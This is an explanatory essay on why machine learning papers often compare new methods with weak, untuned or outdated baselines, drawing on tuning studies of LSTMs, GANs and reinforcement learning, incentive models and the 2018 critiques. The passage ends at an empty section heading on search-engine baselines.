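# Novelty Bias and State-of-the-Art Chasing as Causes of Weak Baselines in Machine Learning and AI Safety Research

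## Why a weak comparison pays the author

In machine learning, a baseline is an existing or simpler method that researchers compare with a new one. A paper that proposes a method usually reports its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems that many groups share, and the case for the method depends on the gap between that score and the baseline's. A baseline is weak if it is untuned, outdated or badly chosen, so that beating it shows little. Novelty bias and state-of-the-art (SOTA) chasing may explain why weak baselines keep appearing. Novelty bias is a preference, among reviewers or authors, for new methods over good results from known ones. SOTA chasing means choosing and presenting research to achieve the best score yet reported on a benchmark. AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, shares many of machine learning's methods and publishing habits.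 Safety teams may also have a stake in the result because they must justify a long-running programme of their own.

### What a baseline is for

A score means little without a comparison. A new classifier that labels 91% of images correctly is impressive if earlier methods reached 80%, but disappointing if a much simpler one reaches 92%. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the comparisons that a new method needs. An ablation removes one part of the method at a time to find out which part produces the gain. A simple baseline shows whether a plainer kind of model does as well, and a comparison with the state of the art shows whether the method beats existing models of similar complexity.

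A poor baseline is hard to spot because it doesn't affect the new method's own score. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that it changes only the interpretation, which can flip from "the baseline is better" to "the new method is better". A poor baseline can also inflate the reported improvement. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a study of automatic tuning for the software that runs language models, one piece of tuned code ran 10.6 times as fast as the naive starting file, but 2.03 times as fast as the version the search had actually improved on.

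Whoever proposes the new method usually decides which of these numbers readers see. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that authors pick the competitors themselves unless the field has one obvious leader, and that they usually re-score those competitors alongside their own model. They have a good reason to re-score, because copying a rival's figure from an old paper can also mislead. In *AutoTuneBench*, the same configuration brought a 17% speedup on one machine and 0.5% on another of the same hardware model. But re-scoring gives the person running the test a stake in the result, and a reviewer sees only the finished table, with no record of how much work went into each row.

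### Untuned, outdated, badly chosen

Most learning methods have settings, called hyperparameters, that researchers must choose before training starts. A baseline left at poor settings is untuned. One example is AdamW, long the standard optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) for language models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned only the learning rate in a training recipe that many papers had copied from GPT-3. A model with 100 million parameters then trained up to twice as fast, a gain as large as the inventors of many newer optimizers had reported over AdamW. When all eleven optimizers were carefully tuned, no other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times.

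An outdated baseline is one for which better results already exist. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, extracted 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from networks of linked items. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a value that another paper had already recorded for the same method. However, a paper with a long table has many chances to count, Ritzert did not correct for multiple comparisons, and some of the paired results may come from different test protocols. Still, the differences were often large. In 38.5% of cases, the better value closed at least half the distance between the method's reported score and the state of the art. Stored scores can mislead in the same way. In the image-classification experiments of *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026), an apparent gain of 9.0 points over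 accuracies kept in a public collection of models became a loss of 3.9 points once the researchers retrained the baselines.

A baseline may be current and well tuned but still be the wrong one to compare against. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, examined large models that predict how a cell's gene activity changes when scientists switch genes on or off. Earlier papers had compared such models with a system that wasn't designed for genes missing from the training data, and with a linear model that apparently fell back on predicting no change at all. Ahlmann-Eltze and his co-authors instead predicted the effect of changing two genes together by adding up the effects of changing each one alone. Every deep-learning model they tested had a substantially higher error than this sum.

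The categories overlap in practice. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* uses a single rule to warn against methods no longer in use, obsolete versions and suboptimal settings.

### The author's choice

Why would a competent author leave a baseline weak? The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An author has a new method that scores *N* and a baseline that scores *B*. Reviewers see the gap, *N* − *B*, and the chance of acceptance rises with it. Some hours remain before the deadline. An hour on the new method raises *N* and widens the gap, while an hour on the baseline raises *B* and narrows it. Let *V* be the value of an acceptance to the author, Δ*P* the drop in the chance of acceptance if the baseline improves, *c* the chance that someone catches the weak baseline, and *F* the penalty if they do. The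 author improves the baseline only if

*c* × *F* > Δ*P* × *V*

Suppose that honest tuning would cut the chance of acceptance from 40% to 25%, and that getting caught with a weak baseline would hurt the author as much as an acceptance would help. Then the author tunes the baseline only if the chance of getting caught is above 15%. If getting caught means only an awkward exchange with a reviewer, and is a tenth as harmful, the author never tunes it, because the chance would have to exceed 150%. This calculation understates the incentive to leave the baseline weak, because it ignores the benefit of spending the same hours on the new method. The incentive reverses where reviewers know what the baseline ought to score and reject papers whose baselines score lower, because a stronger baseline then raises the chance of acceptance.

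The chance of getting caught also depends on what other authors and reviewers do. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related game in which authors weigh a higher chance of acceptance against the extra effort, and reviewers choose between careful checking and quick proxies for merit. Quick reviewing makes acceptance-oriented papers more rewarding to write, and a large number of such papers makes quick reviewing more tempting. Under some conditions the game has two stable outcomes, one with careful review and exploratory research and one with neither, and which one a community reaches depends on where it starts. The model is theoretical and its numerical examples are illustrative, but it suggests how two fields with the same formal rules could differ widely in the quality of their baselines.

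All of this assumes that reviewers reward the gap. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that they do, because a paper's worth is hard to judge and performance has become an easily measured stand-in for it. They add that researchers have little reason to re-implement and benchmark existing methods when a new method is much more likely to be published.

Economists have a general account of what happens when a reward depends only on the measurable part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, cite critics of paying teachers by pupils' test scores, who fear that teachers will drop curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills on the test. Factory workers on piece rates may likewise raise volume at the expense of quality. In the formal model, a worker divides attention between tasks, and the burden on the worker depends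 only on the total. Suppose a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not his attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing to her without that attention. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, draws all his effort to punctuality. With a fixed wage he still does some work, because the model assumes that people are willing to work up to a point without a bonus, and he is content to divide his effort as she asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition is therefore that the best contract of this kind is a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a builder who does not mind risk.

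In a methods paper, the measured task is producing a gap between the new method and the baseline, while care over the baseline goes unmeasured. The author's incentives are in one respect worse than the teacher's. Time spent on curiosity leaves less for test preparation but does not directly lower the test score, whereas time spent improving the baseline directly shrinks the gap that earns the author's reward. The remedy of a fixed wage is also harder to apply to authors, because conferences and journals have to select papers somehow.

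### The winner's curse in numbers

A result chosen for being the best tends to overstate its true value. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and a 2018 essay on machine learning took the phrase as its title. The curse affects baselines in two ways, and simple arithmetic shows how large the effects can be.

An author might compare a new method with an equally good baseline. Each method's score varies across settings, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The author tries 20 settings of the new method and reports the best, but tries fewer settings of the baseline.

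| Settings tried for the baseline | Its expected best score, above average | Expected gap to the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.00 |

If the baseline gets two trials and the new method gets 20, the new method wins by about 0.65 points on average even though it is no better. The benefit of further trials also falls quickly. Two more for the baseline would narrow the gap by about 0.23 points, while two more for the new method would widen it by only about 0.02. An author who wants a gap therefore has a strong reason to avoid even a little extra work on the baseline.

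Whether the 0.65-point gap survives a rerun depends on why the scores vary. If the variation is noise, such as the luck of a random starting point, the winning setting is no better than the others, and the gap disappears when someone reruns both methods. If some settings really are better, the gap remains after any number of reruns. The gain is then real, but the author credits it to the new method when it came from the longer search. The baseline would have gained as much from the same search, but rerunning the author's code can't reveal this unequal tuning.

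*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies researchers tuning a language model's instructions on the same benchmark questions they use for scoring. It defines the winner's curse as the gap between the score of the configuration that happened to look best and the performance to expect on fresh data from the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying. In experiments with eleven open models, correcting the winning score for selection could change the verdict on whether a tuned version beat the default.

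In the other calculation, selective publication inflates gains even when both methods are tuned equally. Suppose that a new method has a true gain of 0.2 points, that each experiment measures the gain with a standard error of 0.5, and that only measured gains above 0.5 are published. That threshold is 0.6 standard errors above the true gain, and about 27% of experiments exceed it by chance. Their average measured gain is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.215, or about 0.81 points, four times the true gain. If the true gain were zero, about 16% of experiments would still exceed the threshold, with an average measured gain of 0.76. A reader of the published papers would see average gains of 0.81 and 0.76 in the two cases and could hardly tell a modest improvement from none.

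### Intent, stopping rules and selection

Some authors may inflate the gap on purpose, but it can also happen without dishonesty. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* includes a survey in which authors often reported their new methods as better than existing ones but never as worse. It also describes researchers who search for a data set on which their method wins, or for a setting that increases its advantage. A table of results does not show how many other data sets or settings the author tried.

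Authors can also produce a weak comparison without noticing, by checking their own method more thoroughly than the baseline. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, give the example of a bug. When a new method produces a strikingly bad result, its authors look for a mistake in the code, but when a competing method does so, they accept the result. Fixing bugs raises the new method's score, while undiscovered bugs keep the baseline's score low. Investigating surprising failures is good practice, and it biases the comparison only because authors' hopes determine which failures surprise them.

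The remaining route is selection, which does not require anyone to respond to incentives, even unconsciously. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue in *The natural selection of bad science* that poor methods can spread because the people who happen to use them publish more, get the jobs and train the next generation. Across 44 reviews of the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011, they found that average statistical power (the chance that a study detects an effect that exists) was 0.24 for small effects and showed no sign of rising, despite decades of advice to increase it. They also built a simulation to test the logic of their explanation.

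Smaldino and McElreath's model contains 100 laboratories, none of which cheats. One in ten of the new hypotheses they examine is true. Journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones. Each laboratory has a statistical power, *W*, and a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100, which represents the rigour of its work. At each time step, a laboratory starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*, so more effort means fewer studies. More effort also lowers the false-positive rate, which is *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*). After each step, the program draws ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the one with the highest accumulated pay-off founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with small random changes. Each run lasted a million steps, and the results average 50 runs for each set of parameters.

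Under these formulas, less rigorous laboratories do better because they publish more often. At the starting values, an effort of 75 and a power of 0.8, a laboratory begins a study in about 63% of steps and has a false-positive rate of 5%. It publishes roughly once every 13 steps, and 36% of its positive findings are false. At the lowest effort, it begins a study at every step and has a false-positive rate of 67%. It publishes almost nine times as often, and 88% of its positive findings are false. When Smaldino and McElreath held power at 0.8 and let effort evolve, effort fell and false discoveries rose as a result.

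They then added replication under conditions that strongly favoured it. Journals published every replication, each counted for half as much as a new result, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still collapsed, and replication only slowed the decline even when it made up half of all studies. Some careless laboratories escape detection by luck, and the highest earners come from this group. This corrects the author's-choice model, in which a large enough penalty always works. A heavy penalty can deter the average laboratory, but where a few top performers fill most of the jobs, careless laboratories that escaped detection can still dominate.

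*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent rebuild of the original model by a programmer who had not yet seen its code. The main result held, but one figure did not replicate because a coding error in the original had prevented a laboratory's own replication rate from affecting its behavior. Effort falls to its minimum with or without the error. In the corrected version, though, laboratories turn almost entirely to replication after about 730,000 steps, because careless replications are an easy way to publish. They return to new hypotheses once effort has fallen far enough for careless new work to be rewarded more.

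The simulation does not model baselines, so it applies to machine learning only by analogy. A group that tunes its baselines properly takes longer over each paper and finds fewer improvements to report, like a high-effort laboratory in the simulation. The later paper *Open science and modified funding lotteries* names two conditions for the selection process: hiring and promotion have bottlenecks, and getting through them depends on numbers people can exploit. The simulation shows that selection would be enough under its assumptions, but not that it has happened. Smaldino and McElreath themselves note that publication volume is rarely the only thing that decides a career, and that in some fields other factors may be enough to keep quality high.

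### Telling incentives from difficulty

Weak baselines also have innocent explanations. Running someone else's method is hard, particularly without usable code. Tuning takes computing power that many groups lack. Authors also know their own methods better than they know other people's. Each of these would produce weak baselines even if the field rewarded only accurate comparisons.

Showing that new methods do worse when other people test them is therefore not enough. Buchka and colleagues came close to the right design in a study of methods for cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. For pairs of methods, they compared the result in the paper that introduced the newer one with the results of later authors who had no stake in either. The newer method won in 18 of 19 introducing papers (94.7%) and in 64.3% of 77 neutral comparisons. Because the pairs are the same,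 general progress in the field cannot explain the drop. But the neutral authors differed from the inventors in skill and choice of data as well as in their stake in the result. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, tried to separate these factors. For each of two tasks, they took two rival methods and tested each one with the study design from the other's paper. Three of the four methods did worse, mainly because the data sets were different, and Nießl and colleagues suggest that expertise and field of application may contribute alongside the authors' stake in the result.

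Better evidence would come from cases in which a good baseline needed few resources. Ellington and colleagues had an AI model write baselines for 36 prediction tasks from studies in leading science journals, using no pretrained models, only ordinary processors and at most 30 minutes per run. On 12 of the tasks, the typical result matched or beat the published deep-learning score. This is evidence that lack of computing power isn't the whole explanation for weak baselines. It is weaker evidence against lack of time or skill, because the original researchers would have taken longer to write such baselines by hand, and in most tasks the AI model could see the score it had to reach. The outdated results that Ritzert counted are harder to excuse, since avoiding one may take no more than looking up a number.

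How a group divides its tuning effort also helps show whether a lack of computing power explains a weak baseline. A group short of computing power should under-tune its own method as well as the baseline. If it ran a long search for its own method and none for the baseline, it had the computing power and chose where to use it. Knowing its own method better could still explain part of that choice, but not when the baseline is a standard method that the group has used for years.

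The strongest evidence that incentives cause weak baselines would come from changing the rewards while keeping the methods, the data and the resources needed for tuning the same. If they do, baselines should improve when researchers earn credit for the best result by any method, old or new, and weaken again when novelty is rewarded instead. Ritzert found lower rates of outdated results on a set of benchmarks with a maintained public leaderboard, which fits this prediction. But a leaderboard makes good baselines easier to find and weak ones easier to catch, so it changes both the difficulty of using a good baseline and the incentive to do so. The incentive explanation would be doubtful if equally skilled people with nothing to gain from the new method left the same baselines just as weak, or if free code and computing time removed the problem without any change in rewards.

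## Tuned language models and the two critical essays of 2018

In the second half of 2017, three research groups re-examined popular methods in fast-moving areas of machine learning. They found that tuning, search budgets and even the choice of code library could change scores as much as the new methods that earlier papers had credited with gains. Two essays published in 2018 presented such findings as symptoms of a wider problem caused partly by what the field rewards. The experiments measured the effects directly, but the essays' explanation of the causes rests mainly on their authors' experience.

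### An old design, properly tuned

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three designs for a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), from 1997, reads one word at a time and updates a memory of what came before. The two newer designs, both from 2016, were the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN), which had set records on several data sets, and NAS, which an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. The best-known test was the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

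Melis and his co-authors gave each design the same total number of trainable parameters, either 10 million or 24 million. An automatic tuner then searched for the best learning rate and several other settings, most of which limit how much the model memorises its training text. Although there were only six or seven settings to tune, the search took thousands of evaluations.

| Design | Best earlier score at a similar size, Penn Treebank | Score after tuning at 24 million parameters, Penn Treebank | Same, Wikitext-2 |
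|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (1997) | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN (2016) | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS (2016) | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

Before this study, both newer designs had better published scores than the LSTM. After tuning, the LSTM beat them both, as well as a published NAS model with 54 million parameters, which had scored 62.4. Another group, working in parallel, got an LSTM of the same size down to 57.3. Melis and his co-authors retrained their best models from different random starting points and concluded that a gap of 1.0 was a reliable difference.

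Results on a second collection, Wikitext-2, show how much the settings matter. Earlier researchers had reused settings tuned on the Penn Treebank. A single-layer LSTM scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2 with such settings and 65.9 with settings tuned on Wikitext-2 itself. That 10.4-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three designs.

On the Penn Treebank, the new tuning improved the LSTM by 10.7 points, NAS by 4.3 and the RHN by 3.2. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that the RHN's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which they call "nearly unavoidable" while developing a model. Uneven tuning effort therefore fits these numbers better than a general shortage of computing power. But the earlier LSTM scores came from other groups' papers, published between 2014 and 2016, so anyone who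 copied those scores had a weak baseline, whatever tuning they did themselves.

The study's comparison was slightly uneven. On the Penn Treebank, Melis and his co-authors tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers but each rival at only one depth, and the score of 58.3 came from the four-layer LSTM. Among single-layer models, the LSTM scored 59.5 and NAS 59.7, which is a tie by their own standard. On a third data set, which tests prediction letter by letter, the LSTM and the RHN tied. Neither reached the best published RHN score, probably because Melis and his co-authors trained for about a tenth as long. In their abstract, they state that properly tuned LSTMs outperform the newer designs, but in their analysis they call the three designs closely matched. Either conclusion undermines the earlier papers' claims that the newer designs were improvements.

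### Equal budgets for image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two competing networks, one to make images and the other to tell them from real ones. By 2017 there were many variants, each claimed to be an improvement. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tested seven of them with near-identical architectures on four sets of images. For each variant and data set, they tried 100 random combinations of settings and retrained the best one 50 times. They scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The experiments would have taken a single graphics processor almost seven years.

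Lucic and colleagues concluded that most GAN variants could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that none consistently beat the "non-saturating" version from the original GAN paper. They also showed that a worse variant with a large search budget could outscore a better one with a small one.

Their results support the point about budgets more strongly than the point about equality. The Wasserstein GAN had a better average than the non-saturating GAN on all four data sets. The difference was negligible on handwritten digits (6.7 against 6.8) but large on clothing images (21.5 against 26.5) and celebrity faces (41.3 against 55.0). A refinement of the Wasserstein GAN did better still on faces (30.0) but much worse on digits (20.3, about three times the non-saturating GAN's score). So some of the newer methods did bring real gains on some data. Lucic and his co-authors also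 warn that harder images and larger networks might reveal bigger differences.

### One baseline, three scores

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested whether a baseline's performance depends on whose code a researcher uses. They ran Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a common baseline algorithm, from three public code libraries with the same settings. The tasks were to make two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, move forward. The table gives the average reward over five runs, with the standard error.

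| Source of the TRPO code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

The choice of library could determine whether a newer method appeared better. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a later algorithm, scored 2,201 ± 323 on HalfCheetah with a network of the same size. That is about 260 points more than TRPO scored with the original authors' code, which is within the margin of error, but about 2,000 points more than TRPO scored with the OpenAI Baselines code. On Hopper, the OpenAI Baselines version of TRPO did slightly better than the original authors' version. The rllab version was weak on both tasks.

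Chance can have a similar effect. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages differed so much that they would have looked like different methods under a standard statistical test. Yet some papers at the time averaged fewer than five runs or reported only their best few. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found that papers also reported different results for the same baseline algorithms because authors often left out the settings they had used.

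An author can get a weak baseline without any bad motive, just by downloading the wrong library. Incentives could still keep the mistake from being found if, as Buchka and colleagues describe, authors accept a rival method's surprisingly low score without looking for an error. Henderson and his co-authors recommend tuning a baseline until it at least matches the performance its inventors reported.

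### The charge of alchemy

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. In a talk written with Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, he said that machine learning had become a form of alchemy. MindBlog's *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018) reproduces part of a news report by Matthew Hutson on the dispute that followed. Rahimi complained that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and have no rigorous way of choosing between them. He recommended ablations and "sliced analysis", which checks whether an overall gain hides losses on some part of the data. Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind told Hutson that a paper was more likely to be published for beating a benchmark than for helping explain how an algorithm works.

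Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, objected strongly in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also said the demand for theory had led the field to neglect neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked well in many situations.

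In his historical argument, LeCun defends using methods that nobody fully understands. This does not address the 2017 experiments, because a researcher can tune a baseline without a theory of why it works. He raised a more relevant objection when he told Hutson that moving too much effort from new techniques to understanding could slow innovation. Careful comparisons do take time and computing power that could go into new methods.

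### "Winner's Curse?"

Rahimi returned to the subject with three co-authors in *Winner's Curse?* (Sculley, Snoek and colleagues, 2018), a short position paper for a workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. They argue that empirical rigour may not have kept pace with the field's advances, and that this has slowed progress in some cases. They point to four pressures: a culture that emphasises wins, the fear of being scooped, a shortage of skilled reviewers and the large number of groups testing ideas in parallel.

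In the simple model of the author's choice, a culture that prizes wins makes a smaller gap worse for the author, and a shortage of skilled reviewers makes the author less likely to get caught. The model leaves out the fear of being scooped, which also discourages tuning because each week spent on it gives a rival another week to publish first.

Parallel testing can mislead readers even when every group tunes its baselines well. Suppose 20 groups each test a useless modification, and each has a 5% chance of seeing a significant gain by luck. The chance that at least one group sees a gain is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only successful groups publish, readers see the gain but not the failures. Publishing the failures too would solve this problem.

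Sculley and colleagues propose, as a starting point for discussion, that authors tune every model they report, including the baselines, and include at least one negative result, in which the new method does no better than the old. The tuning rule would directly reduce the number of weak baselines, provided reviewers can see how much each method was tuned. The rule on negative results would make an unbroken series of wins look suspicious, but an author could satisfy it with a failure on an unimportant task. Neither rule ensures that reviewers will accept a paper once honest tuning has reduced its improvement over the baseline.

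### "Troubling Trends"

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes four bad habits. Three concern how authors write: presenting speculation as explanation, using mathematics to impress, and choosing words that suggest more than the results support. The other, failing to identify the sources of empirical gains, bears directly on baselines.

Lipton and Steinhardt believe that peer reviewers value technical novelty highly. Better results often come from unglamorous work such as cleaning data, tuning settings or applying a known method to a new task. An author who wants to satisfy reviewers may therefore surround the useful change with several new components and skip the ablations that would show which one mattered, which makes the paper look like more work than it was. Lipton and Steinhardt cite the language-model study as a case in which tuning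 produced gains that researchers had attributed to new architectures.

They also describe a study of a reading-comprehension test built from news articles. The study found that a reader could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence, and that simpler neural networks and linear classifiers beat the complicated systems previously tried on the test. This differs from the LSTM case because the weak baseline also hid a flaw in the benchmark, which may not require much comprehension if a simple method does well on it.

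Lipton and Steinhardt suggest several causes. Strong results make authors complacent about their arguments. Most conferences review a paper only once, so reviewers may accept a flawed paper because they can't be sure the authors would fix it before submitting it elsewhere. The field had also grown quickly since about 2012, which left fewer experienced reviewers per paper. In their view, inexperienced reviewers are more likely to demand new architectures, and overworked experts rely on checklists. Journalists and investors add to the pressure. Lipton reports from his own dealings with investors that press coverage of a startup's research sometimes attracts them.

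They propose that reviewers ask themselves whether they might have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. A team that tries three ideas and finds that only one helps can report one simple improvement and two negative results, or it can combine all three ideas, leave out the ablations and attribute the same improvement to a richer method. The first paper is more informative, but a reviewer who values novelty may prefer the second. Reviewers can apply the same test to baselines by asking whether they would have been more willing to accept the paper if its authors had left the baseline untuned.

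### The case for being fast and careless

Lipton and Steinhardt also report objections to their proposals. Several readers of their drafts compared research to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. This method estimates each step from a small sample of the data, and usually reaches a good solution faster than a method that computes every step exactly. Similarly, a field that publishes many rough papers might learn faster than one that publishes a few careful ones.

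The analogy is imperfect because the errors in stochastic gradient descent are random, so they tend to cancel out over many steps, while the errors from weak baselines nearly all favour the new method. This bias would not average out over a large number of rough papers, and it could lead a whole field to adopt more complicated methods for no benefit.

A better objection comes from the 2012 paper that started the deep learning boom by winning the ImageNet image-recognition contest. It combined several techniques without ablations, and later work found some of them unnecessary. Yet the results were so strong, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for ablations may not have been worth it. Melis and colleagues make a related point about language models. When neural networks first overtook older methods, the gains were large enough that sloppy comparisons did not change the conclusion.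 Later papers compared neural networks with each other, and the differences were so much smaller that uneven tuning could easily reverse them. The 2012 paper therefore supports skipping controls when a result is dramatic, but not when the claimed gain is one or two points.

Another objection is that high standards can hold up papers for years, as in economics, and that unusual ideas may suffer most because they begin as speculation. A further objection is that it may be efficient for some researchers to invent methods and for others to test them. The 2017 experiments partly support this, since they retested other people's designs. The drawback is that other researchers may build on a claimed improvement before anyone checks it.

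Lipton and Steinhardt reply that their standards often require only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing, and that authors should set the standards aside when following them would prevent an idea from being shared. They add that many features of the current culture result from the field's success rather than cause it, and that several papers behind that success were careful empirical studies. A few days is a plausible estimate for removing one component and rerunning a small model, but it is much too low for the thousands of evaluations in the language-model study or for the GAN comparison. The reply is therefore weakest on baselines, where good practice can require a lot of computation.

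### How far the essays establish a cause

The 2017 experiments show that published comparisons in three areas were unreliable and that a language-model baseline was much weaker than it needed to be, but they include no data on researchers' motives. Melis and his co-authors think it is almost unavoidable that researchers tune their own designs more heavily, and they see the trade-off between the amount of computation and reliability as the central problem. Henderson and his co-authors found large differences between code libraries, which would cause trouble even for an author with no interest in the outcome. Both explanations concern the difficulty of making fair comparisons, and the experiments cannot separate the effects of that difficulty from those of reward.

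Lipton and Steinhardt title their discussion of causes "speculation" and say they only suspect that the bad habits are becoming more common. They chose their examples mostly from their own work and that of established researchers they admire, to avoid embarrassing students. Because they selected examples this way, the essay cannot show how common the habits are.

The deep-learning boom may have made the problem worse, but it can't have created it. The rapid growth they describe began around 2012, and they cite a 2009 study that had already found a long run of illusory gains over weak baselines in search engine research.

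The essays are useful as testimony because their authors had first-hand experience of reviewing. Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing what tends to convince reviewers, not defending the system. The anecdote shows that at least some researchers write with reviewers' tastes in mind, but not how many do, or whether doing so leads them to neglect baselines.

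### What became of the proposals

Soon after the essays appeared, a one-day workshop at NIPS 2018, *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning*, invited papers on bad practices in the field. A permanent venue for such work has been harder to establish. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the largest conferences still generally had no official process for correcting flawed papers. They propose a track in which reviewers would assess critiques as seriously as new methods.

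Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of an optimizer whose inventors claimed it beat a widely used one. Another researcher found that the inventors had tuned the baseline badly. He said publicly that the community would not value a paper correcting the error, and he documented it only on Twitter. He already had the finding, so lack of skill or computing power cannot explain why he did not write it up. This is one person's account, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes, but it suggests that a weak baseline can go uncorrected in the literature even after someone has caught it.

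Not all researchers follow the recommendation to tune all baselines either. Wen and colleagues' 2025 retest of optimizers, eight years after the LSTM study, again found that fair tuning removed most of the claimed advantage over a standard method. They also found that the ranking of optimizers often changes during training, so a researcher who stops the comparison early may pick the wrong one as best. Schaeffer and his co-authors cite a 2021 reinforcement learning study that re-evaluated more than 16 prominent publications and found that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their authors had claimed.

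Ablations seem to have caught on more widely. In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) lists extensive ablations among the de facto requirements that favour rich laboratories. In his view, reviewers still pay a "complexity premium", treating large models and elaborate training as signs of depth, a complaint similar to Lipton and Steinhardt's. He wants authors to derive a specific prediction from an idea and test it in the simplest suitable setting, and he asks reviewers not to reject a paper mainly because it sets no record. His paper offers an argument without measurements, but it shows a tension in the 2018 proposals, since each extra experiment that reviewers demand makes a result more reliable and also makes it harder for a small group to publish.

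Automation could ease that tension by making the experiments easier to plan and run. *AblationBench* (2025) tests whether language models can plan ablations, using 83 conference papers that already contained some. Of the 105 ablations the best model proposed on a development set, 58 matched ones in the papers and only seven others were worthwhile additions. This suggests that authors who run ablations choose them fairly well, but it isn't evidence about those who run none.

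Easier ways to produce baselines matter more as reviewers become scarcer. Ellington and colleagues note that submissions to ICLR rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026. Their AI-written baselines typically closed 95.5% of the distance between a trivial guess and the published deep-learning score. On a smaller set of nine tasks, withholding the text of the original paper made little difference, so the AI model mostly needed the data and a description of the format. However, the approach works only where the data are public, 23 of the 180 attempts in the main experiment produced no usable predictions, and on six of the 36 tasks the typical baseline closed less than half the distance. Even so, a reviewer or a conference could run such a check without relying on the author, who gains if the baseline is weak.

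## Search engines: a decade of improvements that did not add up

Every year since the 1990s, a US government agency has tested search systems from many teams on the same queries and published the scores. Authors can cite the best scores as strong baselines without running any code, and reviewers can look them up. Yet two surveys, together covering 1998 to 2018, found that authors often compared new methods with much weaker systems.

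### Scoring a search engine

In ad hoc retrieval, the basic task of a search engine, a system ranks a collection of documents by their likely relevance to a query. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides shared test collections for this task, each containing documents, queries and human judgements of which documents are relevant to which query. In *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020) reproduce a query about black bear attacks and note that assessors might disagree over whether a document on brown bears counts. Such disagreements change a system's score but usually not how it ranks against other systems.

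The usual score is mean average precision. For each query, the scorer goes down the ranked list and, at each relevant document, records what share of the documents so far are relevant. If a query has two relevant documents, ranked first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is their mean, 0.75. A missed relevant document counts as a share of zero. The system's score is the mean of the average precision over all queries, and on the collections discussed here a score above 0.3 is good.

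### Ten years without a trend

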